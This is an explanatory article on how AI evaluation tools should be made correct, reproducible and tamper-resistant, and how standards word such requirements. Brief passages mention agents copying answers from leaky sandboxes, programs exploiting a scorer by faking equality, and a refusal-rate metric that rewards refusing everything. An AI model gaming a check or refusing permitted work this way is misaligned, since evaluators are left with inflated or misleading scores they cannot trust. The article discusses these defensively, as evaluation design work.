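# Requirements for the correctness, reproducibility and tamper-protection of AI evaluation tools, and how standards bodies set them

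## What is an AI evaluation tool, and why set requirements for it?

An AI evaluation tool is a program that puts questions or tasks to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, scores the answers and reports a result. Engineers often call it a harness. When a company states that its new model answers 80% of a set of science questions correctly, the figure usually comes out of such a program, which fetched the questions, sent them to the model, compared each reply with a reference answer and worked out the percentage. A single question or task is a test item, and the AI model or agent that answers it is the tested system. (An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by typing commands into a computer.)

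*Inspect* is one widely available tool of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, develops it with Meridian Labs. It is open source, includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations and connects to over 20 model providers. Another is Moonshot, which Singapore's AI Verify Foundation makes for developers, compliance teams and the owners of AI systems.

An AI evaluation tool can break and still print a plausible number, whereas ordinary software that breaks tends to stop or show an error. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 evaluation harnesses, explains that the output is usually an average over many items, so a fault may appear only as a small shift in the score. About 8% of the 16,560 bug reports, feature requests and user questions classified in the study concerned code that ran normally but computed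 something wrong, and this count leaves out errors that users didn't notice.

### One test item's way through a tool

Inspect's documentation includes a small set of cybersecurity questions. One is how to store passwords securely for a login system. The reference answer is to use a strong hashing algorithm, which scrambles the password irreversibly, and a salt, which is random data added to the password before hashing.

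The item is first stored, typically in a table with one column for the question and another for the reference answer. The tool makes small conversions as it reads the item. In Inspect's version of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the table gives the right option as a number counted from zero, and the code turns that number into a letter. If that conversion were off by one, a system that answered every question correctly would score zero. Someone who deleted the hardest items from the table without being noticed would raise every later score.

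Next, the tool wraps the question in a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every item. The template for the password question includes instructions to act as a security expert and reply in a few words. Templates and scoring often depend on each other. In Inspect's example for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the template includes an instruction to finish with a line that begins "ANSWER:", and the scoring code searches for that line. If somebody removed the instruction, correct solutions without that line would count as "No answer" and the score would drop, although the tested system had not changed.

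The finished prompt then travels over a connection to the tested system, usually through a provider's paid interface. In Moonshot this connection has its own configuration, with the access key, the time limit for a reply and settings specific to the model. According to *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States), two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision. If a tool connects to the wrong version or a weakened copy, it can compute the score correctly but still attribute it to the wrong system.

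Unlike a password question, which needs only a reply, a test of an agent needs somewhere for the agent to work. The tool therefore provides a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent can run commands without affecting anything else. In Inspect's "capture the flag" example, the agent searches an isolated Linux machine for a hidden string of text and has up to three attempts to submit it. If whoever built the sandbox left a solution file in it, or left open an internet connection that the task did not need, the agent could copy the answer and the score would be too high.

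The reply now goes to the scorer, the part of the tool that decides whether an answer meets the criterion. For the flag exercise, a text search is enough. The password question has many acceptable phrasings, so Inspect sends the reply and the reference answer to a judge model, a language model that grades the reply. Unless the user names a different model, the tested system grades its own answers. A lenient judge inflates the score. The score can also be too low if the scorer compares text too literally, for example by rejecting "3+2x" where the reference says "2x+3". An unauthorised edit to the judge's instructions can change the marks on every item.

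Aggregation combines the marks on single items into one figure, and it can be done in several ways. If the system answers the password question three times and is right once, the item scores 1/3 under a rule that averages the attempts, 1 under a rule that counts any success, and 0 under a majority rule. The figure also depends on how the tool treats failed connections. If the system answers 60 of 100 items correctly and 20 are lost to connection errors, a tool that counts the lost items as wrong reports 60%, while a tool that silently drops them reports 75%.

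Meanwhile, the tool writes a run log, the stored record of the run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs, the judge model's own records, the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. A faulty log can weaken the evidence for a published score without changing the score itself. The UK AI Security Institute's list of fixes to Inspect includes one for a function that left out certain items when it read a log back. Anyone who recomputed a score from such an incomplete reading, or from a log that someone else had edited, could get a different number.

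The report comes last. In a worked example in the AI Verify Foundation's *Components of Moonshot*, the tested system answers a request that it should have refused, and the tool reports a score of 50% and a grade of C. If the boundary between grades were misplaced, the same 50% could become a B, and a buyer who read only the grade could not detect the error.

### A faulty tool and a badly chosen test

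The Moonshot example also shows that an evaluation can mislead even when the tool makes no mistake. The test is meant to find out whether a system resists giving away data, and its metric is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that the system declines to answer. A system that refused every request would get full marks, but the refusal rate would be a poor guide to how well it protects data while doing its job.

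Evaluators call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Zhao and colleagues separate the benchmark, which defines what to measure (the tasks, reference answers and metrics), from the harness, which defines how to measure it, and treat the two as independent engineering problems. Fragile software gives unreliable results even when the metric is sound, and a worthless test is still worthless when the software is reliable. Requirements for evaluation tools address the harness, so they can secure the computation, but the choice of test needs its own justification.

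A wrong reference answer is the test's fault if the test's author wrote it down, and the tool's fault if the tool introduced it while converting a number to a letter. Strict answer formats are harder to classify. Black, Arbeid and colleagues warn in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, the UK institute's rules for outside contributors, that an overly strict format can make a model look less capable than it is. Whether that counts as a defect in the tool depends on what the test's author specified about format, and if the author specified nothing, nobody can show that the tool is right or wrong. So a test needs a written specification before anyone can demand that a tool compute it correctly.

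The tool can also influence which tests evaluators choose. The International Network's guidance cautions that automating grading pushes evaluators towards tests that a machine can easily score.

### Who relies on the score, and what they need from the tool

Developers use scores to compare one version of a model with the next. They hold the tool, the items and the logs, so they can at least investigate an odd result. Buyers are less able to do so, because they typically see only a number and a description of the test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Regulators rely on scores that somebody else produced, often the company they regulate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose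 AI models requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Safety institutes run tests themselves and publish tools for others, so a defect in one shared tool can affect many organisations' results.

Five requirements follow from the faults described above.

- Correctness: the tool computes the score that the test's specification defines.
- Reproducibility: a person who repeats the scoring, or the whole test, gets the same result or one within a stated range.
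- Traceability: a reader can follow a reported score back to the exact items, versions, settings and outputs behind it.
- Access control: only people and programs with permission can read the items, change the settings or edit the results.
- Protection against alteration and loss: the software, items and logs stay as they were, and the people responsible can detect any unauthorised change and recover what has gone missing.

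Access control covers who can read the test items as well as who can change them, because a system trained on the items may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Black and colleagues ask contributors to put a fixed, unique string of characters in each evaluation's files so that the institute can later detect whether the files ended up in a model's training data.

### The vocabulary of checking

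Verification means checking that software meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is fit for its intended use. If a kitchen timer should ring after ten minutes, timing it against a clock is verification. Checking whether the cook can hear it from the garden is validation, and a timer can pass one check and fail the other.

Tool qualification is documented evidence that a software tool can be relied on for a stated use. A firm might run a new payroll program on fifty payslips that its accountants have already worked out by hand, and file the results. Those results support using the program for monthly salaries but not for foreign pensions, because none of the fifty payslips covered them.

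Integrity means that nobody has changed software or data without authority. Official definitions differ on whether it also covers loss. NIST's glossary entry for *data integrity* covers only unauthorised alteration, while its entry for *integrity*, which takes its wording from US law, also includes improper destruction. A deleted log is as useless to an auditor as a falsified one, so a requirement for evaluation tools is better if it names both alteration and loss.

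The lot number on a jar of peanut butter lets an inspector trace it to the factory and day it was made. A version number provides some of the same traceability for an evaluation. The International Network's guidance suggests version numbers with three parts. The first changes when the evaluation's design changes, the second when something is added or adjusted, and the third when bugs are fixed. Scores from versions that differ in the first part may not be comparable.

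### Laws, standards and guidance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the standards for software. Their drafting rules define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, but a standard is binding only when a law or a contract refers to it.

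ISO and IEC publish a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing, or when a proposal lacks the support it needs to become an International Standard. A Technical Specification may contain requirements. Competing specifications can exist on the same subject, but none may conflict with an existing International Standard. A Technical Report only provides information and cannot contain requirements or recommendations. An International Standard is not necessarily strict, since ISO also publishes codes of practice and guidelines under that title.

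Voluntary guidance needs no formal consensus, and readers are free to ignore it. Examples include NIST's draft AI 800-2, released for comment in January 2026, and the International Network's document, which builds on that draft. Despite its title, the *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* is one institute's set of conditions for accepting work, and it binds contributors only because the institute can turn them away. Contributors must supply unit tests (checks of one component by itself) for any scorer they write, along with a log in which a model or a person completes at least one item. An automated test of the whole chain is "highly recommended" but not required.

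In ISO and IEC documents, that difference depends on single words. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as objectively verifiable criteria that anyone claiming conformance has to meet without deviation. "The tool shall store the scorer's version number with every result" meets that definition because an inspector can check the logs. "The scorer shall be accurate" would meet it only if it also specified how accurate, on which items and by what check. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out others. "Must" marks a constraint from outside the document, such as a law of nature or of a particular country, rather than a requirement of the document itself.

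Even the non-binding parts of a standard, worded with "should", can have consequences. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety in standards, point out that after an accident or dispute, a judge or contractual partner may conclude that a company knew these parts and ought to have followed them. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider leaving it out if it is not.

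## How can a tool be shown to compute the right score?

Errors in evaluation tools are often found by chance. Hugging Face Evaluate, a library of metrics, includes mean intersection over union, which measures how closely a system has outlined the objects in an image. The code ignored areas that the system had outlined by mistake, so it computed recall, a more generous measure. It ran without an error message, and the fault was found only when a user checked the output against another implementation. In LM Eval, an evaluation harness, a bug gave a small Llama model near-perfect scores on a whole set of summarisation tasks, which a user noticed by comparing the scores with published ones.

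Zhao and colleagues describe both cases in their May 2026 study of 57 popular, recently active open-source harnesses on the code-sharing site GitHub. They collected the 19,638 reports that people had filed there by early January. Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 377 by hand. They then adjusted a language model until it matched their agreed labels about 89% of the time, and used it to sort the rest. After they removed reports unrelated to running an evaluation, 16,560 remained.

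Missing features made up 24.3% of these reports and poor documentation 20.3%. Another 17.2% concerned missing checks on inputs, outputs or the tool's internal state. Wrong computations made up about 8% of all reports but 25.9% of those about the scoring stage. Interface mismatches, where one part of a tool delivers data in a form the next part does not expect, made up about 3%. Only 22.8% of the tools studied can estimate the statistical uncertainty of a score, and 8.8% can alert users when a score drops from one run to the next.

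These shares measure how often people complain, but a rare kind of fault can still ruin every result. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go out of date, describes such a fault in its authors' own 3,700-line harness. Two parts written in different programming languages interpreted the same message differently, and the harness silently recorded all script failures as successes.

### Faults in tests of agents

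Testing agents involves more software, which can break in more places. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a shared harness partly to eliminate bugs that each team would otherwise reintroduce. They tested it with 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000.

Some of the faults the team met turn a technical failure into a wrong answer. Providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and an agent that hits the limit without retrying may return nothing, which the evaluation software marks as incorrect. Other faults came from shared libraries. One library recognised reasoning models by a pattern that matched only OpenAI's o-series names, so it could not use GPT-5's reasoning until somebody updated it. In three of the benchmarks, agents ran into a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle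 in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The team could not tell how many of those tasks the agents would otherwise have completed.

The official repository for TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, supplies an agent that learns from worked examples, and those examples included items from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent before an automated analysis of the logs revealed the leak, and they discarded the results.

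Their own leaderboard needed corrections too. Its page *Claude Code* lists an accuracy of 77.78% for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. In a notice on the page *CORE-Bench Hard*, the maintainers say they fixed a few grading errors in the results for Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code by scoring manually, and now consider the benchmark solved. A reader who saw only the 77.78% would think that agents still could not complete a good deal of the test.

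### Tests that would have caught them

A standard must first require a written specification of each metric. The specification should give the formula and state which answer counts if a reply contains two, how to treat an empty reply, whether a lost connection counts as a failure, and how the tool rounds. These details can affect the score more than the behaviour under study does. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a comparison of safety scores under different agent software, the researchers had fixed in advance a rule for extracting the model's answer from its reply. A second scorer, which they wrote later and more hastily, relied on a single cruder pattern and introduced errors of 32 to 41 percentage points, enough to distort the ranking.

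The specification also needs a rule for good answers that its author did not foresee. Anthropic warns that advanced models can find creative solutions that a fixed test does not allow for. The tool could send such cases to a person instead of marking them wrong.

Once the specification exists, a developer can run known-answer tests, which feed the tool cases whose correct result is known in advance. It is important that some of the cases are wrong answers. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) shows why. The researchers' harness for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, defined the function that checks a program but never called it. Correct programs would have passed, as they should, so a test with only correct programs would have found nothing amiss. A single program known to be wrong would have exposed the fault. By the time the researchers noticed, they had trained several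 models with this scorer supplying the reward, and they had to drop them from the analysis. (Their code also had a weakness that a program could exploit by pretending to equal any expected result, but deliberate cheating by the tested system calls for other defences.)

Known-answer tests need to cover the whole chain as well as single components, because many of the faults above arose between components. A developer can replace the tested system with a dummy that returns prepared replies, say seven right and three wrong, and run the whole chain. If the reported score is not 70%, something between the stored item and the printed report is broken. This test would have caught the harness that recorded failures as successes.

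Boundary tests do the same for cases at the edge of what the specification covers, such as an empty reply, a reply cut off at the length limit, a file with one item, a score exactly on the line between two grades, or an unusual data layout. LM Eval's code for BBQ, a test of social bias, relied on answers meaning "unknown" always being at certain positions in a list. It misclassified more than 8,000 answers in a dataset with a different distribution of answers.

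Sometimes nobody knows the correct score, for instance when a metric rates the similarity of two texts on a continuous scale. Zhao and colleagues recommend metamorphic testing, which checks whether the score changes as it should when the input changes. Replacing a flawed answer with a perfect one should never lower a similarity score, and shuffling the items should not change an average. Such tests can show that a tool is wrong, but a tool whose scores are off by a constant factor could still pass them all.

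**Data passed between parts.** Many of the recorded faults would get through the format checks that most programs run on incoming data. COMET, a tool that scores translations, accepted a valid setting for one of its mathematical functions, but two of its components failed to pass the setting on and used a different function. In LM Eval, the same Llama model scored 61.5% on a trivia test when run with one piece of software and 7.0% with another, because the two handled text and generation settings incompatibly. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a measurement error at first looked like a dramatic increase in bias. Models never chose the option "unknown" on BBQ because the data kept the answer choices in a separate field from the question.

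A requirement for messages between a tool's parts should cover their meaning as well as their format. The receiving part could confirm that every item has arrived exactly once, that the labels come from the agreed list, that nothing has been cut short, and that "no reply", "connection failed" and "wrong answer" remain distinct. An inspector can test this by deliberately corrupting a message and checking whether the tool stops.

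If two programs written independently from the same specification give the same scores, a coding error in either is less likely. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, reports a check of this sort, comparing scores from a rewritten evaluation harness with 18 published scores. The median difference was about two points. Two programming results differed by roughly 13 points, which the paper attributes to different choices in generating and processing the answers.

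That check supports the new harness only weakly, because the models were run again and differences in scoring were mixed with differences in the answers. A stricter test runs both programs on the same stored answers and compares the scores item by item, so any disagreement must come from the scorers. Even this test will miss an error if both programmers misread the specification in the same way.

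**Changes and known faults.** A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The natural way to test an evaluation tool is to rescore stored run logs with the old and new versions and explain every mark that differs. This requires no new queries to the tested system, so it is practical to do after every change. The alerts that 8.8% of harnesses offer warn of a falling score, but they don't show whether the tested system or the tool has got worse. The test also has to be run after changes made by others. Kapoor and colleagues found that when OpenAI removed one parameter from its interface for two new models, several agents stopped working, although their code had not changed.

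Finally, developers need to tell users about the faults they know of. Zhao and colleagues propose that each harness come with a machine-readable document on what it covers, what it depends on and where problems have tended to occur. None of the 57 harnesses uses such a document to declare missing functions, such as uncertainty estimates. The document would help someone with an old score if it listed the affected versions and metrics, and the direction and rough size of the error.

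### How scoring errors change the score

Code can meet its specification perfectly and still misjudge some answers, particularly when the answers are free text. Two rates describe how often. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of right answers that the scorer accepts, and specificity (Sp) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the tested system's true accuracy is p, the right answers add p × Se to the score, and the wrong answers that slip through add (1 − p) × (1 − Sp):

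measured accuracy = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose that Se and Sp are both high, at 0.95 and 0.98. If a system's true accuracy is 60%, right answers marked as right add 0.57 to its score and wrong answers marked as right add 0.008, so the tool reports 57.8%. If the true accuracy is 90%, the tool reports 85.7%. Both scores are too low, and the better system loses more, so the gap between the two shrinks from 30 points to 27.9.

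Scoring errors can also raise a score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect scorer overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below a certain level and understates it when the true accuracy is above that level. The level is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), where Se is the scorer's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. It is about 29% for the scorer just described. For a judge model with Se 0.9 and Sp 0.7 it is 75%, so this judge overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than 75% of the time.

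A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a scorer's errors are split between right and wrong answers. Suppose two scorers each agree with people on 95% of a sample, half of it right answers and half wrong. The lenient scorer has a sensitivity of 0.99 (it accepts 99% of right answers) and a specificity of 0.91 (it rejects 91% of wrong ones). The strict scorer has the reverse. If a system truly succeeds on 10% of dangerous tasks, the lenient scorer reports 18% and the strict one 10%. If a system truly gets 90% of easy questions right, the lenient scorer reports 90% and the strict one 82%. Which scorer is better depends on the test, and a buyer or regulator needs both rates to work that out.

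In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline or shop customer and can change records in a database. Im scored each episode in four ways. The benchmark's own scorer compared the final database with a reference. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the transcript twice, once without the company's policy document and once with it. A simple rule checked whether the agent changed the database and whether the task called for a change. Two people then labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any of the verdicts.

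When asked twice about the same episode, the judge without the policy gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scorer on only 56.2% of episodes. Such consistency is weak evidence of correctness, since a judge that passed every episode would be perfectly consistent.

According to the human labels, weighted to represent all the episodes, the agents handled 56.8% of the tasks correctly. Im reports the share of all episodes that each method wrongly passed and the share it wrongly failed. From these shares, one can calculate Se, Sp and the success rate each method would report. The table includes a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Im tried on the 120 labelled episodes.

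| Method | Se | Sp | Reported success rate (true rate 56.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scorer | 0.80 | 0.84 | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 0.97 | 0.08 | 94.9% |
| Simple rule on database changes | 0.97 | 0.50 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, without the policy | 0.77 | 0.70 | 56.7% |

The smaller judge accepted nearly everything. About 26% of the stronger judge's verdicts were wrong, but its overall success rate was nearly correct because its wrong passes and wrong failures happened to cancel out. With the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), it would report about 72% for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. These rates are rough because they come from 120 episodes, but the differences between the methods are far too large for that to matter much.

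If Se and Sp are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true accuracy:

p = (measured accuracy + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a measured 57.8% and the first scorer's rates, the correction gives back 60%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works badly for poor scorers. The smaller judge's Se and Sp sum to about 1.04, so the correction divides by about 0.04 and magnifies any sampling error more than twentyfold.

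### Checking a judge model against people

Estimating Se and Sp for a judge model requires human labels. People grade a sample of answers, the judge grades the same sample, and the evaluator counts the disagreements in each direction. The sample need not be huge. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with Se 0.9, Sp 0.7 and a measured accuracy of 30%, about 200 labelled answers narrow the uncertainty in the corrected score to a range of ten points.

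Lee and colleagues show that correcting a score for the judge's measured error rates stays unbiased even if right and wrong answers occur in different proportions in the labelled sample and in the test. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this assumes the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on which model wrote it, so error rates measured on one system may not apply to another.

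Fiedler tested the assumption that a judge has the same error rates for different models, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The assumption failed badly. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A different method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

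So a standard should ask for Se and Sp for each tested system, with confidence intervals and the number of labels used to estimate them. This is expensive because every new system needs fresh human grading. Fiedler allows sharing the rates once someone has shown they are stable for a particular judge and set of models. If the rates are not stable, or the judge is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim, which seems right.

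An average over all cases can hide serious mistakes. In Im's labelled sample, agents made 11 changes to the database that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. The simple rule caught all 11, but the smaller judge passed them all, with or without the policy document. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy and none with it, but with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people considered fully correct. Because adding one document to the prompt can change a judge's scores this much, a validation result applies only to the judge model with the prompt and settings tested. It should also list errors on serious cases separately.

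The human labels are also imperfect. Im's two annotators, Im and a colleague from the same organisation, initially agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84% of episodes. They agreed on whether it had complied with the policy in only 65%, rising to 74% after a meeting to align their criteria. None of the four methods matched the final compliance labels better than marking every episode compliant. The compliance criterion has to be made clearer before it makes sense to require a specificity of 0.95 from a judge model, because two careful people reading the same policy still disagreed about a quarter of the time.

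### What a passed test proves

Suppose a scorer grades 300 answers, drawn at random from the kind it will grade in use, and makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When there are no mistakes, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

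Se and Sp matter separately, so each needs its own count of test cases. If 180 of the 300 answers are right and 120 are wrong, a test with no scoring errors bounds the share of right answers rejected at about 1.7% and the share of wrong answers accepted at about 2.5%. A standard that requires "300 test cases" without specifying the mix of right and wrong answers could produce almost no evidence about one of the two measures.

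The calculation fails if the test cases are unrepresentative. Suppose a mathematics scorer rejects every answer written as a fraction, and a tenth of real answers are fractions. If the 300 test cases contain only whole numbers, the scorer can get them all right while its real error rate may be 10%. Adding more whole-number cases would not reveal the fault. Developers usually pick test cases by hand to provoke failures, which is a good way to find bugs but not to estimate the error rate, so a tool also needs to be tested on a random sample of real answers. Answers that the developer has already used to fix the scorer don't count towards this sample, because the fix was designed to score them correctly.

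The cases must also be independent. Im's 2,160 episodes are 24 repetitions of each of 90 tasks, so Im's analysis treats the task as the unit. Counting the episodes as 2,160 separate cases would give far too tight a bound. A judge model adds another complication because its verdict on the same answer can vary from run to run.

Even a representative sample can stop matching the cases a judge has to score, because users start to ask different things or a company changes its policy. *PromptOps* (2026), a study of how to maintain judge prompts, uses the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement with people that can occur in this way, even though the judge itself stays the same.

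When the judge model changes, evidence gathered before the change describes a different scorer. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three model families grade the same machine-learning research proposals to test the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen's new version was more lenient, and the evidence that Gemma's was stricter was weak.

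Mistral's update was much worse. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and when the researchers picked the top 30%, 59% of the selection changed. It still wrote a sensible, specific justification for each proposal, and every reply that the researchers checked was in the right format, so neither a format check nor a quick read of the explanations would have revealed the problem. The same version could still tell good work from bad on code reviews, which shows that a tool that passes a test on one kind of material may still fail on another.

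Zhang and Yang propose testing each new version of a judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of reference cases before it grades anything that matters. If all scores have only moved up or down, the evaluator can recalibrate. If the order of the cases has changed, the evaluator needs to score earlier results again with the new judge. If the scores have bunched together, the evaluator should not use the new judge for that task. The reference cases have to resemble the real ones here too, since Gemma's shift was almost three times as large on the reference set as on the wider pool of proposals. A standard could require this check whenever the judge's model, prompt or settings change. It could also require fresh human labels before anyone reuses the old Se and Sp.

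## How reproducible can an AI test result be?

A tool that scores every answer correctly may still report 60% for a system on Monday and 62% on Tuesday. People use "reproducible" for three different requirements, and whether this change in score is a fault depends on which one applies.

Rescoring is the easiest requirement to meet. It means computing the score again from the stored run log without querying the tested system. The tool has to store every output in full, the reference answers, the scorer's exact version and the rules for missing answers and averaging. If the scorer is ordinary code, a standard can demand an exact match on every item. If it is a judge model, its verdicts can vary, so the tool should store the verdicts and rescore from them. Scorers that do heavy calculations may need a small tolerance. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026)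 had coding agents improve a program that learns to predict flight delays. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. When they retrained and rescored a finished program, the score matched the recorded one to within about 0.0002. Separate runs of the same agent typically differed by about 0.01.

In a rerun, the tested system answers all the test items again, with the same tool and settings. The tool has to fix the prompts, sampling settings, time limits and sandbox, and record which model version the provider served. Identical results are realistic only if the evaluator also controls the machines that run the model. Otherwise a standard can only require results to agree within a stated tolerance.

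Independent reproduction means that another party gets a consistent result with its own set-up. This requires a full published specification, because the second party has to guess anything the first left out. The rewritten harness in the dQwen3.5 paper produced scores that were usually close to the published ones but far off on two programming tests, so one tolerance may not suit every test.

A standard could also require agreement on a coarser claim, such as which system is best. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, each agent's score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, but first, second and last place never changed. Rankings are less stable when the systems are close. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that when combinations of agent and model were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the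 time.

### Why reruns differ at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time.

Repeating an AI test often doesn't produce the same result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

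The same AI test can give different results because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Running a language model involves a vast number of sums. The server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up each sum in the way that is fastest for that batch size. When the server gets busier, the order of addition changes and the probabilities shift very slightly. This seldom matters, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, the shift can change which one is more probable, and all the later text builds on the token that changed.

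Running a model normally involves no operation that depends on which processor core finishes first, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary because cores finish in a random order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same answers. An evaluator who uses a shared server can't arrange that, because other users send requests too.

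Small differences between runs are more likely to change the result of a long task. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 short tasks ten times each at temperature zero. Each task required a model to call the right software function. Depending on the model, only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks changed between right and wrong. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, results changed between just two runs on 11.5% of tasks for one model and 12.7% for another, also at temperature zero.

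Rounding also depends on the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers changed with the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) when models used a common 16-bit number format. It recommends 32-bit numbers to anyone who relies on a single run at temperature zero. Providers have a reason to use lower precision (quantisation) instead, because it saves memory and money, and they may not tell their customers.

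Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but they had no record of which build the provider was running under each name. Comparing outputs over time can reveal a switch to a cheaper or less precise version, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). Chen and colleagues log the model identity that the provider returns with each call and abort the test if it changes. This works only if the provider updates the identity when it changes the model.

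Changes in an agent's surroundings can also affect its results. An agent that searches the web may find a page that did not exist last week. If a run has a time limit, a slow connection can lead to a wrong answer. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reduced this risk by limiting each run's processor time and excluding the model's own work from that limit, so a slow provider could not use it up.

Judge models can also add variation, although they aren't always the main source. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent across 32 scenarios. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, and about 60% of the variance came from a formal check of whether the agent had completed the task. The agent passed that check on all five runs in 15 scenarios, failed it on all five in one, and had mixed results in the other 16.

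### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the low-level programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer modes based on this idea. These modes slow the programs down by amounts that vary a lot. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of 24% to 36% in SGLang's output per second on bulk workloads, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites losses of up to 52%. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found losses of up to 74% with vLLM and much larger models.

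Newer methods avoid much of this slowdown. CoRun keeps the fast programs but pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model is writing, so the order of addition stays fixed. It produced 15% to 324% more output per second than vLLM's exact mode. LLM-42 generates text the fast way, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size, and discards any token that comes out differently. Customers can ask for this on individual requests. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed an exact answer, SGLang's exact mode slowed all of them and cut the total from 931 tokens per second to 415, while the total with LLM-42 was 911. LLM-42 would suit a provider for whom evaluations are a small part of the traffic.

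These guarantees are narrow. CoRun's holds only for the same hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs. The paper includes a proof that relies on known properties of the software, but the direct test used only 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most eight tokens of output. Some methods cover more setups. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) deals with different numbers of GPUs, and *IsoMoE* mentions others that produce identical results on different hardware.

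A standard could therefore require exact reruns when an evaluator runs a downloadable model on its own machines and the test doesn't use the live web. For a model behind a provider's interface, a standard could require them only if the provider offered a mode that reproduces outputs exactly and kept the tested version available.

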